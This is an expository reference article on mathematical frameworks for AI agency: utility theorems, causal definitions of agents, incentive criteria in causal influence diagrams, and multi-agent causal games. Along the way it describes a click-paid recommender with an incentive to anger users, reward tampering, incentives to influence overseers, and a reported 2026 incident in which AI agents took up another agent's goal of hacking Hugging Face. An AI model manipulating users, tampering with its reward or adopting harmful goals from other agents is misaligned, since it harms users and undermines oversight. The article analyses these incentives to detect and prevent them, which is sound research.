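# Candidate mathematical frameworks for agency and goal-directedness: what each has proved

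## What would a mathematics of agency have to explain?

Loosely, an agent is a system that chooses actions because of what it expects them to bring about. This definition includes people and excludes rocks, but it is unclear whether it includes a thermostat, a chess engine, a company or an AI system that books flights. Since the 1940s and 1950s, economists and statisticians have had a standard mathematical model of an ideal agent, which holds its beliefs as probabilities and picks the action with the best average result. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have found this model inadequate, and several groups have proposed repairs or replacements.

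Causal-model definitions identify agents by how they respond to changes around them. Active inference comes from neuroscience, and its proponents use a Markov blanket to mark the statistical boundary between a system and the rest of the world. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s for networks of linked probabilities. Logical induction deals with beliefs about unproved mathematics, infra-Bayesianism covers environments too complicated for the agent to describe, and finite factored sets address the origin of the variables that other theories start with. Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures compose, provides a language for building agents out of parts.

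### The questions

An alignment question asks whether an AI system's goals, beliefs or incentives fit what people want, and people can ask one without a formalism. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses the example of a delivery drone. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, so people near it have reason to ask whether it has a goal, and which one. They also need to know what it believes, because even a drone with a friendly goal will set the pizza down in traffic if its map mislabels a highway as the destination. If the designers train the drone on customer ratings, it has an incentive to do anything that raises them, including pressuring customers, so people should also ask whether it would gain by influencing its overseers.

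For calculators and compilers, Levine accepts the old reply that software has no goals and that the goal always belongs to the operator. But when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what the agent was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By Levine's account, another AI agent had supplied that goal, so an investigator could not explain it by a human's intention.

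### A working vocabulary

A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. "Below 19 degrees, switch on the heater; otherwise switch it off" is a complete policy for a thermostat. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, and an ideal agent maximises the expected value of that number. The drone's utility function could be 1 if the pizza reaches the right door and 0 if it does not. *Regret* is the gap between what an agent obtained and what the best policy would have obtained. A doctor who cures 60 per cent of patients where the best policy would cure 80 per cent has a regret of 0.2 cures per patient. A *world model* is an account of how the environment behaves and how actions change it, whether the agent stores that account or only behaves as if it did. The drone's faulty map is part of its world model.

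The remaining terms come from the study of cause and effect. A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables and arrows in which each arrow marks a direct causal influence, for example fire → smoke → alarm. In the basic theory the arrows form no loops, and the probability of any combination of values is then a product with one factor per variable:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid \mathrm{pa}(x_i)),$$

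where $\mathrm{pa}(x_i)$ stands for the direct causes, or parents, of $x_i$. Each factor describes one mechanism.

An *intervention* replaces the normal mechanism of one variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Levine's example is a smoke machine. Suppose there is a fire on one day in a hundred, that a fire produces visible smoke 90 per cent of the time, and that smoke appears on 5 per cent of the other days. Someone who sees smoke should put the probability of fire at about 15 per cent (0.009 divided by 0.0585). Someone who made the smoke with a machine should leave it at 1 per cent, because the smoke no longer depends on whether there is a fire.

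*d-separation* is a graphical rule for finding which variables must be independent, given others, in every distribution that fits a causal graph. Two variables are independent given the known variables if every path between them is blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. If both neighbouring arrows on the path point into a variable, it blocks the path unless its value, or the value of something downstream of it, is known. Any other variable along the path blocks it only when its value is known. In fire → smoke → alarm, once you know whether there is smoke, knowing whether there is a fire doesn't help you predict the alarm. In fire → smoke ← smoke machine, the two causes are independent until you see smoke. Learning that the machine is on then makes a fire less likely.

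### The standard picture

In Levine's version of the standard model, the world is at each step in a state $z_t$ that the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation $x_t$, chooses an action $a_t$, and the world moves on. The world model consists of a rule $p(x\mid z)$ for which observations each state produces, a rule $T(z\mid z',a)$ for how actions change the state, and a starting distribution over states. The agent's belief $q_t$ is a probability distribution over the hidden state, and the agent updates it in two moves:

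$$\bar q_t(z)=\sum_{z'}T(z\mid z',a_{t-1})\,q_{t-1}(z'),\qquad q_t(z)\propto p(x_t\mid z)\,\bar q_t(z).$$

The left-hand equation updates the agent's previous belief to account for its last action. The right-hand one is Bayes's rule, which raises the probability of states that made the new observation likely. Suppose a drone assigns equal probability to two doors, and a camera that is right nine times in ten then indicates the left one. The drone's probability for the left door rises to 90 per cent. The agent then follows the policy with the highest expected utility, $\mathbb{E}[u(\tau)]$, where $\tau$ is a complete trajectory of states, observations and actions, and the probabilities come from the world model. For this drone, landing at the left door has an expected utility of 0.9, and landing at the right door has an expected utility of 0.1.

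Why should preferences take the form of a number to average? The best-known answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four axioms for preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other.
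- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the agent mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

For a finite set of outcomes $\Omega$, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that

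$$L\succeq M\iff\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}L(\omega)\,u(\omega)\ \ge\ \sum_{\omega\in\Omega}M(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

The function $u$ is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so $au+b$ with $a>0$ works equally well. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. If she finds a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok, then Bangkok must have utility 3/4 when Amsterdam is set to 0 and Cardiff to 1. If Amsterdam is set to 1 and Cardiff to 5, Bangkok must have utility 4. The numbers therefore have no absolute meaning, and nobody can compare them between two people without further assumptions.

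The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. An agent that has A, and prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, will trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to trade C for A. It ends up with A again and less money.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dropped that assumption. His agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world ("a miserable wet stroll if it rains, a very comfortable one if not"). From six axioms on such rankings he derived both a utility function and a unique probability function, which can be interpreted as the agent's desires and beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, several philosophers object that an agent can satisfy Savage's axioms while its actual desires and beliefs are quite different from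 the ones the theorem attributes to it. On that view, the probabilities summarise the agent's choices and need not correspond to anything in its head.

### Why the theorem does not detect agents

Checking a system's choices against the axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem cannot show whether it has a goal, because every system passes if outcomes are described finely enough. Whatever a system did, some utility function ranks that exact history above all others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits this point to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah.

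Any policy $\pi$ maximises expected utility for some utility function, whatever the world model. For a run of $N$ steps, let $u(\tau)$ be the number of steps at which the action was one that $\pi$ might have chosen given the history so far. Following $\pi$ always scores $N$, and no policy can score more. The argument applies to a chess engine and also to a creature that only twitches, an example from AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, note an even simpler construction, a constant utility function, which makes every policy optimal. They observe that when a system is described in this way, any predictions the description produces are vacuous, though not false.

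It would be wrong to conclude that the theorem has no content. With outcomes fixed in advance it forbids things that people actually do. In a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400 when all the other tickets pay nothing. If only the money counts, no utility function fits both choices. Cancel the 66 tickets that pay the same either way, and the first choice requires

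$$0.34\,u(2400)>0.33\,u(2500)+0.01\,u(0),$$

while the second requires the reverse.

But the contradiction disappears if "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" counts as a different outcome from plain "nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar move by philosophers who defend transitivity, who argue that if the context changes how an option looks to the agent, the description of the option should include the context. This is a reasonable way to defend a person suspected of inconsistency, but it means the theorem can't detect goal-directedness on its own, because it has no rule for how finely outcomes may be described. Anyone who wants to measure goal-directedness from behaviour has to get that rule from somewhere else.

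Shah's point removes one argument for goal-directed AI, but there are other decent reasons to expect goals in advanced AI. Levine points out that agents caught in money pumps end up poorer, so competition may select for systems that look like maximisers of some objective. Reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, scores actions with a numerical reward, and a system that twitches for its own sake will usually score badly. Both arguments are claims about how AI systems come to exist, and they would need their own evidence.

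An observer who grants that a system has a goal must still work out which goal it has. If a drone lands on a highway, its goal may have been to deliver a pizza using a bad map, or it may have had a good map and the goal of landing on the highway. Levine notes that an observer can't recover both the goal and the world model from behaviour alone without further assumptions, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

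### What the standard picture assumes

The new frameworks mostly challenge four assumptions, the most familiar of which is unlimited deduction. Exact Bayesian updating requires summing over every possible state, and choosing the best policy requires searching a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with time. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) therefore turns to Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, which evaluates a decision relative to the information, time and resources the agent had when making it. The laws of probability also require certainty about every logical consequence of what one is certain of, a problem that faster computers would reduce but not remove. A chess player who knows the rules but is unsure whether White can force a win already violates this requirement. Logical induction is an attempt to describe reasonable uncertainty for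 such a player.

The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning also assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. A drone that considers only two maps, both wrong, will shift its confidence between them as evidence comes in but never learn the correct map. An agent smaller than the world it lives in will usually have no hypothesis that matches the true environment, and infra-Bayesianism starts from this problem.

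A mathematics of agency would also have to explain where its variables come from. In the example, fire, smoke and alarm were given. Savage's framework requires a list of states and a list of outcomes, and the formal causal models of Jørgensen and colleagues start with a list of variables and their possible values. An engineer studying a trained neural network has no such list, only a very large array of numbers, none of them labelled "overseer". Finite factored sets are an attempt to derive variables, and the causal order among them, from something more basic.

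Finally, a mathematics of agency has to explain where the agent ends and the world begins. The standard model assumes this boundary when it specifies what counts as an observation and what counts as an action. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss a common design in reinforcement learning, the actor-critic system, where the boundary can be drawn in more than one place. The critic learns to predict the reward, and the actor picks actions that the critic rates highly. Neither component maximises the reward, but the pair behaves as though it does, so the system's apparent goal depends on whether one treats it as one agent or two. *Mathematical approaches to the study of agents*, a survey that starts from the definition of life, includes individuality among its three requirements for an agent, along with goal-directedness and an asymmetry in how the system and its surroundings interact. Researchers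 working on the free-energy principle hope to find the boundary in the statistics of the system.

### Three tests

A framework can drop one of these assumptions without helping to answer the alignment questions. This reference uses three tests to judge whether a framework helps. The tests were chosen for this reference and are not agreed on in any field, and someone who values these theories as pure mathematics or as biology could reasonably prefer others.

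1. Can someone state the question without the framework?
2. Does the theorem go beyond its definitions?
3. Can its assumptions hold, at least roughly, for a system someone could build?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem passes the first test. It establishes when a single number per outcome can summarise an agent's choices under risk, a question an economist could ask without having heard of the theorem. A question about the properties of an object that exists only inside one formalism would fail, unless someone could restate it without that formalism.

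Whether the theorem passes the second test depends on what the outcomes are. If they are sums of money, the theorem rules out the Allais choices, which the definition of a lottery alone does not, but if they are complete histories, it rules out no behaviour. It is therefore useful to check what the theorem forbids. A new framework for agency can also turn out to be an old one in different notation. Decision theorists face a similar difficulty when two different formulas represent the same preferences, and *Realism and representations in decision theory* asks whether such formulas describe different psychologies or differ only in notation.

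The word "roughly" matters in the third test because an agent may only come close to satisfying a theorem's assumptions. A program that ranks gambles over a few hundred outcomes can satisfy the four axioms exactly, but no program can do so for every trajectory of a robot in a city. The classical form of the theorem doesn't cover agents that satisfy the axioms only approximately. A result does better on this test if it still yields a slightly weaker conclusion when its assumptions are slightly false, rather than no conclusion at all.

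The record has a separate entry for whether outsiders have used a result, because use is not a reliable guide to merit. Economists and game theorists routinely model agents as maximisers of expected utility, and inverse reinforcement learning, a subfield of machine learning, tries to infer from behaviour the utility function that an agent is maximising. All of this work relies on a theorem that does not distinguish an agent's actions from a twitch.

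## What makes a system an agent in a causal model?

A creature that only twitches can pass for an expected-utility maximiser because the classical theorem depends only on the choices the creature actually makes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. The twitching creature does not meet this definition, because it would twitch in the same way whatever the effects.

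Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit, by contrast, would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. An earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and others counts a system as an agent if an objective function gives a short description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues argue that this definition could misclassify the rock as an agent. The definition also works poorly for very simple systems, because a single yes-or-no choice can't be compressed any further.

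### Mechanisms as variables

Kenton and colleagues state the definition exactly using a *mechanised causal graph*. This is an ordinary causal graph with a *mechanism variable* $\widetilde V$ added for each variable $V$. The value of $\widetilde V$ is the rule by which $V$ depends on its parents. In fire → smoke → alarm, the value of the smoke's mechanism variable is the rule "a 90 per cent chance of smoke if there is a fire, 5 per cent if not". An arrow from one mechanism variable to another means that changing the first rule changes the second.

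Most causal models have no such arrows. Changing how easily fires produce smoke, for example, doesn't change how an alarm reacts to smoke. Machine-learning researchers often assume that all mechanisms are independent in this way. Their standard example is that altitude affects temperature in the same way in every country. Kenton and colleagues point out that the assumption fails where there are agents, because an agent's decision rule depends on other mechanisms.

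Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right ($D$), but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose ($X$) with probability $p=0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility $U$ is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Its chances are

$$\text{right: } pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.70,$$
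$$\text{left: } (1-p)q+p(1-q)=0.225+0.075=0.30.$$

So the mouse should go right. If someone changes $q$ to 0.1, the two numbers swap and it should go left. In general, the advantage of going right is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, so changing the ice can also reverse the best choice. With $p=0.25$, the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose, so it should choose the side less likely to have the cheese. The mechanised graph therefore has arrows from both $\widetilde X$ (the ice) and $\widetilde U$ (the cheese) to $\widetilde D$ (the mouse's decision rule).

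The mouse can only adapt to a change it can learn about. Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it on the ice many times. An intervention on a mechanism changes the odds in every trial, and the experimenter waits until the mouse has adjusted before recording its behaviour. If the experimenter instead moves the cheese in one trial after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse's rule does not change, and this counts as an intervention on the variable $U$, not on its mechanism.

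### From experiments to a diagram

The mouse responds to the ice and to the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate the two by cutting arrows. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets any cheese. It then has no reason to respond to the ice, so the position was only a means. An arrow $\widetilde W\to\widetilde V$ is *terminal* if it passes two checks:

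- $\widetilde V$ still responds to $\widetilde W$ after someone has cut $W$ off from everything it affects.
- $\widetilde V$ stops responding to $\widetilde W$ once someone has cut $V$ off from everything it affects.

The arrow from $\widetilde U$ to $\widetilde D$ passes both tests. The utility has no downstream variables, so there are no effects to cut, and if the mouse's choice no longer affected where it went, the mouse would have no reason to follow the cheese.

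Three algorithms use this idea. Algorithm 1 uses experiments to build a mechanised causal graph with its terminal arrows marked. For each pair of variables, it holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other changes. Algorithm 2 converts that graph into a diagram of agents. It labels $V$ a decision if a terminal arrow enters $\widetilde V$, labels $W$ a utility if a terminal arrow leaves $\widetilde W$, and assigns connected decisions and utilities to the same agent. For the mouse, it returns one decision, $D$, and one utility, $U$. Algorithm 3 converts a diagram of agents into a mechanised graph, using d-separation to work out which mechanisms each decision rule should respond to.

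Theorem 1 is the main result. If a system really is a game between agents, Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover its true diagram, given five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from those of every other agent. A decision must affect at least one of its own agent's utilities.
2. Every agent chooses optimally in every situation, under every intervention on mechanisms.
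3. An agent that is indifferent between several rules always breaks the tie in the same way.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents through any deterministic function.

Theorems 2 and 3 show that Algorithms 2 and 3 undo each other. Converting a diagram of agents into a mechanised graph and back returns the original diagram. Converting a mechanised graph into a diagram of agents and back also returns the original graph, provided that the graph came from a game that satisfies the assumptions and that every mechanism with an incoming mechanism arrow has at least one incoming terminal arrow. When these conditions hold, an engineer can switch between describing a system in terms of goals and in terms of causes without losing information.

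The part of Theorem 1 that excludes false positives was almost entirely contained in its assumptions, because the proof directly uses the assumption that terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions. For example, natural selection thickens a species' fur when winters get colder, so fur thickness would presumably receive a terminal arrow from survival. Only the assumption that such cases don't occur keeps the theorem from classifying fur thickness as a decision.

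The other part of the theorem, that the algorithms find every decision, is harder to prove. The proof constructs one experiment in which the utility is 1 exactly when the decision is 1, and another in which this relation is reversed. An agent that chooses optimally must change its decision between the two, and this change reveals that it is an agent. So under these assumptions, someone who can run every experiment can detect every decision-maker.

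Nobody can run every experiment on a real system, and no trained system chooses optimally under every intervention. Even without the full assumptions, Algorithm 2 finds any decision whose rule changes in response to the available interventions, though it may also produce false positives. The number of experiments is a more serious obstacle, since the basic form of Algorithm 1 tries every combination of settings for all the other variables. Kenton and colleagues mention that faster procedures exist, but these usually require further assumptions.

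### Thermostats, frozen policies and language models

Suppose someone rewires a thermostat to control an air conditioner instead of a heater. As Levine describes it, the thermostat will keep the air conditioner running as the temperature drops, making the room colder. It does not adapt to the change, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

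In reinforcement learning, likewise, the training process counts as an agent because training the system in a changed environment would produce a different policy. After training, the learned policy is frozen and generally does not count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

This result is awkward for alignment because people who worry about a deployed system want to know what it will pursue, and a frozen policy can pursue something competently across every situation it meets without satisfying the definition. The policy may also pursue something other than what the training process rewarded, and treating the two as a single agent hides this difference. Levine cites experiments by Langosco and others in which systems trained on one objective acted on a different one in a new environment.

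Language models are harder to classify because the result can depend on whether the modeller includes the conversation in the diagram. A deployed model usually has fixed weights, which makes it look like a frozen policy. Suppose a user tells it that a command which used to archive files now deletes them, and it stops using the command. If the diagram includes the conversation as something the model observes, the model's policy is the map from conversations to actions, which hasn't changed. If the diagram leaves out the conversation and records only what the model does in one task after another, its decision rule has changed, and the algorithms would label its choice a decision.

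Kenton and colleagues' treatment of a simpler learner supports counting the model as an agent. They consider a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the payoffs. The program's code stays fixed between picks, but its rule for making the next pick depends on the earlier payoffs, and their procedure labels its pick a decision. A language model that learns from the earlier part of a conversation is similar. On this reading, it is odd but not absurd that the same model can be an agent in a long conversation and not in a single reply.

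Experiments can test whether models adapt in this way. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a benchmark that puts language-model agents in a workspace with an official workflow and a shortcut they can discover from logs, notes and schedules. In one pair of variants, the shortcut is permitted in both but useful in only one. Switching between these variants is close to an intervention on a mechanism, because it changes what the action achieves but not whether it is permitted. A model that takes the shortcut equally often in both variants is not taking it because it is useful.

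In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), frontier language models changed their behaviour in response to incentives in a bargaining task and a committee task. In both, the incentive was part of the task's structure, for example as an expected penalty subtracted from the payoff. An incentive that was only stated in the prompt, in an email-sorting task, had little apparent effect, as the researchers had predicted before running the experiment.

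The models' failure to adapt in the email task, as they did in the bargaining task, doesn't establish that they aren't agents there. They may not care about the stated incentive, may not believe the statement, or may fail to connect it to the choice in front of them. Kenton and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that agents know about every intervention and respond optimally. An experimenter who can't assume that can still treat adaptation as evidence of agency, but can conclude much less from its absence. Kenton and colleagues' criterion also classifies a system as either an agent or not, whereas a later measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, comes in degrees.

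### What a diagram can prove about incentives

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph with added nodes for decisions and utilities. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) studied diagrams with one decision and asked which incentives can be identified from the arrows alone, without knowing any probabilities.

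They prove criteria for four kinds of incentive. Each criterion is *sound*, meaning that if the diagram fails it, no choice of probabilities and payoffs can produce the incentive. Each is also *complete*, meaning that if the diagram meets it, some choice does produce the incentive, though others may not.

| Incentive | What it asks about a variable $X$ | When the diagram allows it |
|---|---|---|
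| Value of information | Could the agent do better if it observed $X$ before choosing? | With $X$ added as an observation, $X$ is d-connected to a utility downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to changes in $X$? | A directed path leads from $X$ to the decision, after removing the arrows from useless observations |
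| Value of control | Could the agent do better if it also set the rule for $X$? | A directed path leads from $X$ to a utility, after the same removal |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the agent's influence on $X$ matter for its utility? | A directed path leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility |

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, illustrates value of information with a system that recommends a daily calorie intake. The right intake depends on how active the user is, which the system can't observe. It can observe a step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from that count, both of which are correlated with activity. But once the system knows the step count, the estimate is d-separated from the user's fitness, so it has no value, whatever the numbers in the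 model are. The user's true activity level does have value of information, so the system would gain from learning it.

Response incentives matter for fairness. In a hypothetical example from Everitt and colleagues, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the example's causal diagram, race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects the quality of education, which affects grades. Gender affects none of these. An accurate predictor must use the school, so the diagram allows a response incentive on race. The incentive disappears if the designers remove the predictor's access to the school.

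Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy is *counterfactually unfair*, meaning that changing the attribute would change the decision for some applicant. The absence of a response incentive guarantees only that at least one optimal policy ignores the attribute, and training may find a different one. In the example, a predictor that observes gender can still respond to it even though gender carries no useful information.

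In other settings, designers want a response incentive. For example, an AI system should respond to its shutdown button, but a diagram with no path from the button to the system's decision immediately rules this out.

### A recommender paid for clicks

The best-known use of these diagrams is to analyze an algorithm that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for each click. Its designers want it to choose posts that suit the user's interests without changing the user's opinions. Value of control is too broad to show whether the algorithm has an incentive to change those opinions, because it covers everything that affects clicks, including the user's initial opinions, which the algorithm cannot influence. Everitt and colleagues introduced instrumental control incentives to exclude such variables.

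The definition uses a nested counterfactual. Write $\mathcal U_{X_d}$ for the utility the agent would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$, while everything else stayed as it was. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$, given observations $\mathrm{pa}^D$, if for some $d$ every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}^D]\neq \mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal U\mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

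Suppose the algorithm can show a political post or an apolitical one. A calm user clicks on apolitical posts 40 per cent of the time and on political posts 30 per cent of the time. But political posts make users angry, and an angry user clicks on them 60 per cent of the time. The optimal policy is therefore to show the political post, for an expected 0.6 clicks. If the user saw that post but held the opinions they would have had after an apolitical one, the expected number of clicks would fall to 0.3. Because of this difference, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The whole advantage of political posts here comes from making the user angry, since a calm user is more likely to click on an apolitical post.

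In the diagram, a path leads from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest breaking this path by rewarding the algorithm for predicted clicks instead of real ones. They say the prediction must be based on the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions has no effect on the reward. The prediction would come from a separate model, which they suggest training on posts offered one at a time.

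Kenton and colleagues found a gap in this solution. Designers commonly train the model of the user on past clicks, which depend on how people's opinions shifted in response to earlier posts. If people reacted differently, the model would predict different clicks, which would change the reward and the algorithm's policy. A mechanised graph shows this as a chain of arrows from the mechanism of the user's opinions, through the mechanism of the reward, to the decision rule. The ordinary diagram looks the same whether or not the chain exists, so an engineer who used it alone could declare an unsafe design safe. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical criteria are reliable only when no arrows enter the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

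This is a substantial restriction. It is also a good sign for the framework, because the mechanised graphs exposed a mistake in a published safety argument. The mistake concerned whether the recommender still gains from changing what people think, a question anyone could have asked without the notation.

### How much the criteria establish

The four criteria vary in how far they go beyond their definitions. For instrumental control incentives, the soundness proof is nearly immediate, since a decision can't affect a utility through $X$ if no path runs through $X$. This simple argument has the advantage of covering any policy, optimal or not, so it still applies to a badly trained system.

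Completeness was harder to prove for value of information. Two d-connected variables are statistically dependent in some model, but observing one may still not increase an agent's expected utility. Everitt and colleagues had to construct a model in which it does. Nielsen and Jensen attempted a proof in 1999 using a slightly different criterion. Taken literally, that criterion fails to detect that the high school is useful in the grades example.

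Everitt and colleagues list several limits. The criteria don't measure how strong an incentive is, so a diagram can't show whether a recommender would gain a lot or very little by manipulating people. The modeller has to know the causal relationships, and diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. Instrumental control incentives also leave out side effects. If every optimal policy makes users angry as a side effect, but their anger has no effect on the reward, there is no instrumental control incentive on their anger.

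An agent can also have an incentive without acting on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates instrumental control incentives, which concern what optimal policies would gain from, from intentions, which concern the reasons an agent chose its policy. Both require that the agent's decision can affect the outcome. But a recommender with an incentive to change opinions may have chosen its posts for some other reason.

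*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly criticises the graphical analysis as descriptive, but from an engineer's point of view. It proposes installing an incentive in a running AI agent and measuring whether the agent's behaviour changes. An incentive that never enters the agent's decision problem has no effect, however anyone describes it. A diagram can rule out an incentive before anyone has built the system, while measurement is possible only afterwards.

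*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language-model agent draw a causal influence diagram of its task, refer to it when acting, and revise it as it learns more. Outsiders can inspect the diagram, which is useful, but the theorems offer little extra assurance because they apply only if the diagram is correct, and the system whose safety is in question drew it. Earlier applications of these diagrams include analyses of reward tampering, where a system interferes with its own reward signal, and of whether systems let people interrupt them. Members of the same research group wrote several of these analyses.

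### Several agents

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extended the diagrams to *causal games*, in which several agents each have their own decisions and utilities. In the running example, a worker who knows whether he is hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system sees only whether he went. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard-working applicant, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard-working one.

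Suppose nobody goes to university, so the firm learns nothing about individual applicants. If half of them are hard-working, the firm's average payoff per applicant is 0.5 if it hires everyone and −0.5 if it rejects everyone. If the share of hard workers falls to one in five, these payoffs become −1 and −0.2. The firm would then do better to reject everyone, but it will switch only if it knows about the fall. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention *pre-policy* if the agents can take it into account when they choose their policies, and *post-policy* if it comes too late for that.

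The same distinction applies to safety testing. If an AI system can't detect a change in its surroundings, the test shows how its existing policy performs after the change. If it can, the test shows how the system adapts. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) covers cases in which some agents know about an intervention and others don't, and proves that every causal intervention on a causal game breaks down into a small set of primitive ones.

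With several agents, it also becomes less clear who the agents are. In an actor-critic system, for example, an actor follows a critic's ratings. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that when a reasonable-looking diagram of this system shows the critic as the only agent, the graphical criterion wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward. In practice it tries to influence both. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms return a diagram with two agents, to which the single-agent criterion does not apply. The researchers noted that a coarser diagram without the critic gives the intuitive answer, but they had no proof that omitting the critic was legitimate.

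Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the coarse actor-critic diagram is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. This means that intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention first and making it on the coarse model. In the coarse diagram, the combined system chooses the best response for the reward itself. The result answers whether the system seeks reward, a question that makes sense without this formalism, for an idealised system that makes a single decision.

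They also prove that a non-trivial agent can't appear at the coarse level if it is made only of parts whose mechanisms never respond to anything, provided that the coarse description keeps every distinction among the variables that feed into it. People worried about groups of AI systems would want this kind of result, but it doesn't cover the case that worries them, in which the parts adapt.

Their simulation of voting gives a rough measure of collective agency. Five countries with 1,000 citizens between them voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the outcome by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with predicting no change, this method reduced the error by 95 per cent under a system that charges voters for the costs they impose on others, and by 89 per cent under a rule that picks the median vote. When a randomly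 chosen citizen decided for everyone, the error rose by 9 per cent, so a country run that way doesn't behave much like an agent, at least in this simulation.

The assumptions of Theorem 1 fail in two further cases. In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly. Because the robot and the human have the same utility, Kenton and colleagues' procedure merges them into a single agent. This error matters because assistance games are a popular model of well-aligned AI. The other case has two agents who each affect only the other's utility. Each could still benefit from being known to follow a certain rule, as when someone makes a credible threat. The assumptions exclude that kind of strategy, and the procedure labels one of the agents as an ordinary chance variable.

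### Who chooses the variables?

The algorithms find the arrows between variables, but a modeller has to choose the variables. Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show that the results depend on this choice. A blueprint affects the thermometer that a factory builds, and the thermometer affects whether the readings are correct. If the modeller includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint is still a decision, but its utility is the thermometer.

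Kenton and colleagues find none of these descriptions unreasonable, and conclude that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame the modeller has chosen. This is harder to accept for an AI system than for a thermometer. If one engineer's diagram includes the overseer's beliefs and another's doesn't, the two engineers may reach different conclusions about what the system is trying to achieve. When a modeller leaves out a utility, nothing in the diagram shows that it is missing. The algorithms instead label one of its causes as a utility, so something the system pursues only as a means appears to be one of its goals.

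They advise choosing variables that people care about and know how to measure and change, and whose values don't logically exclude one another. They require the same of the mechanisms, which is demanding. An experimenter can show a user a different post, but it is unclear how anyone would change the rule by which people form opinions.

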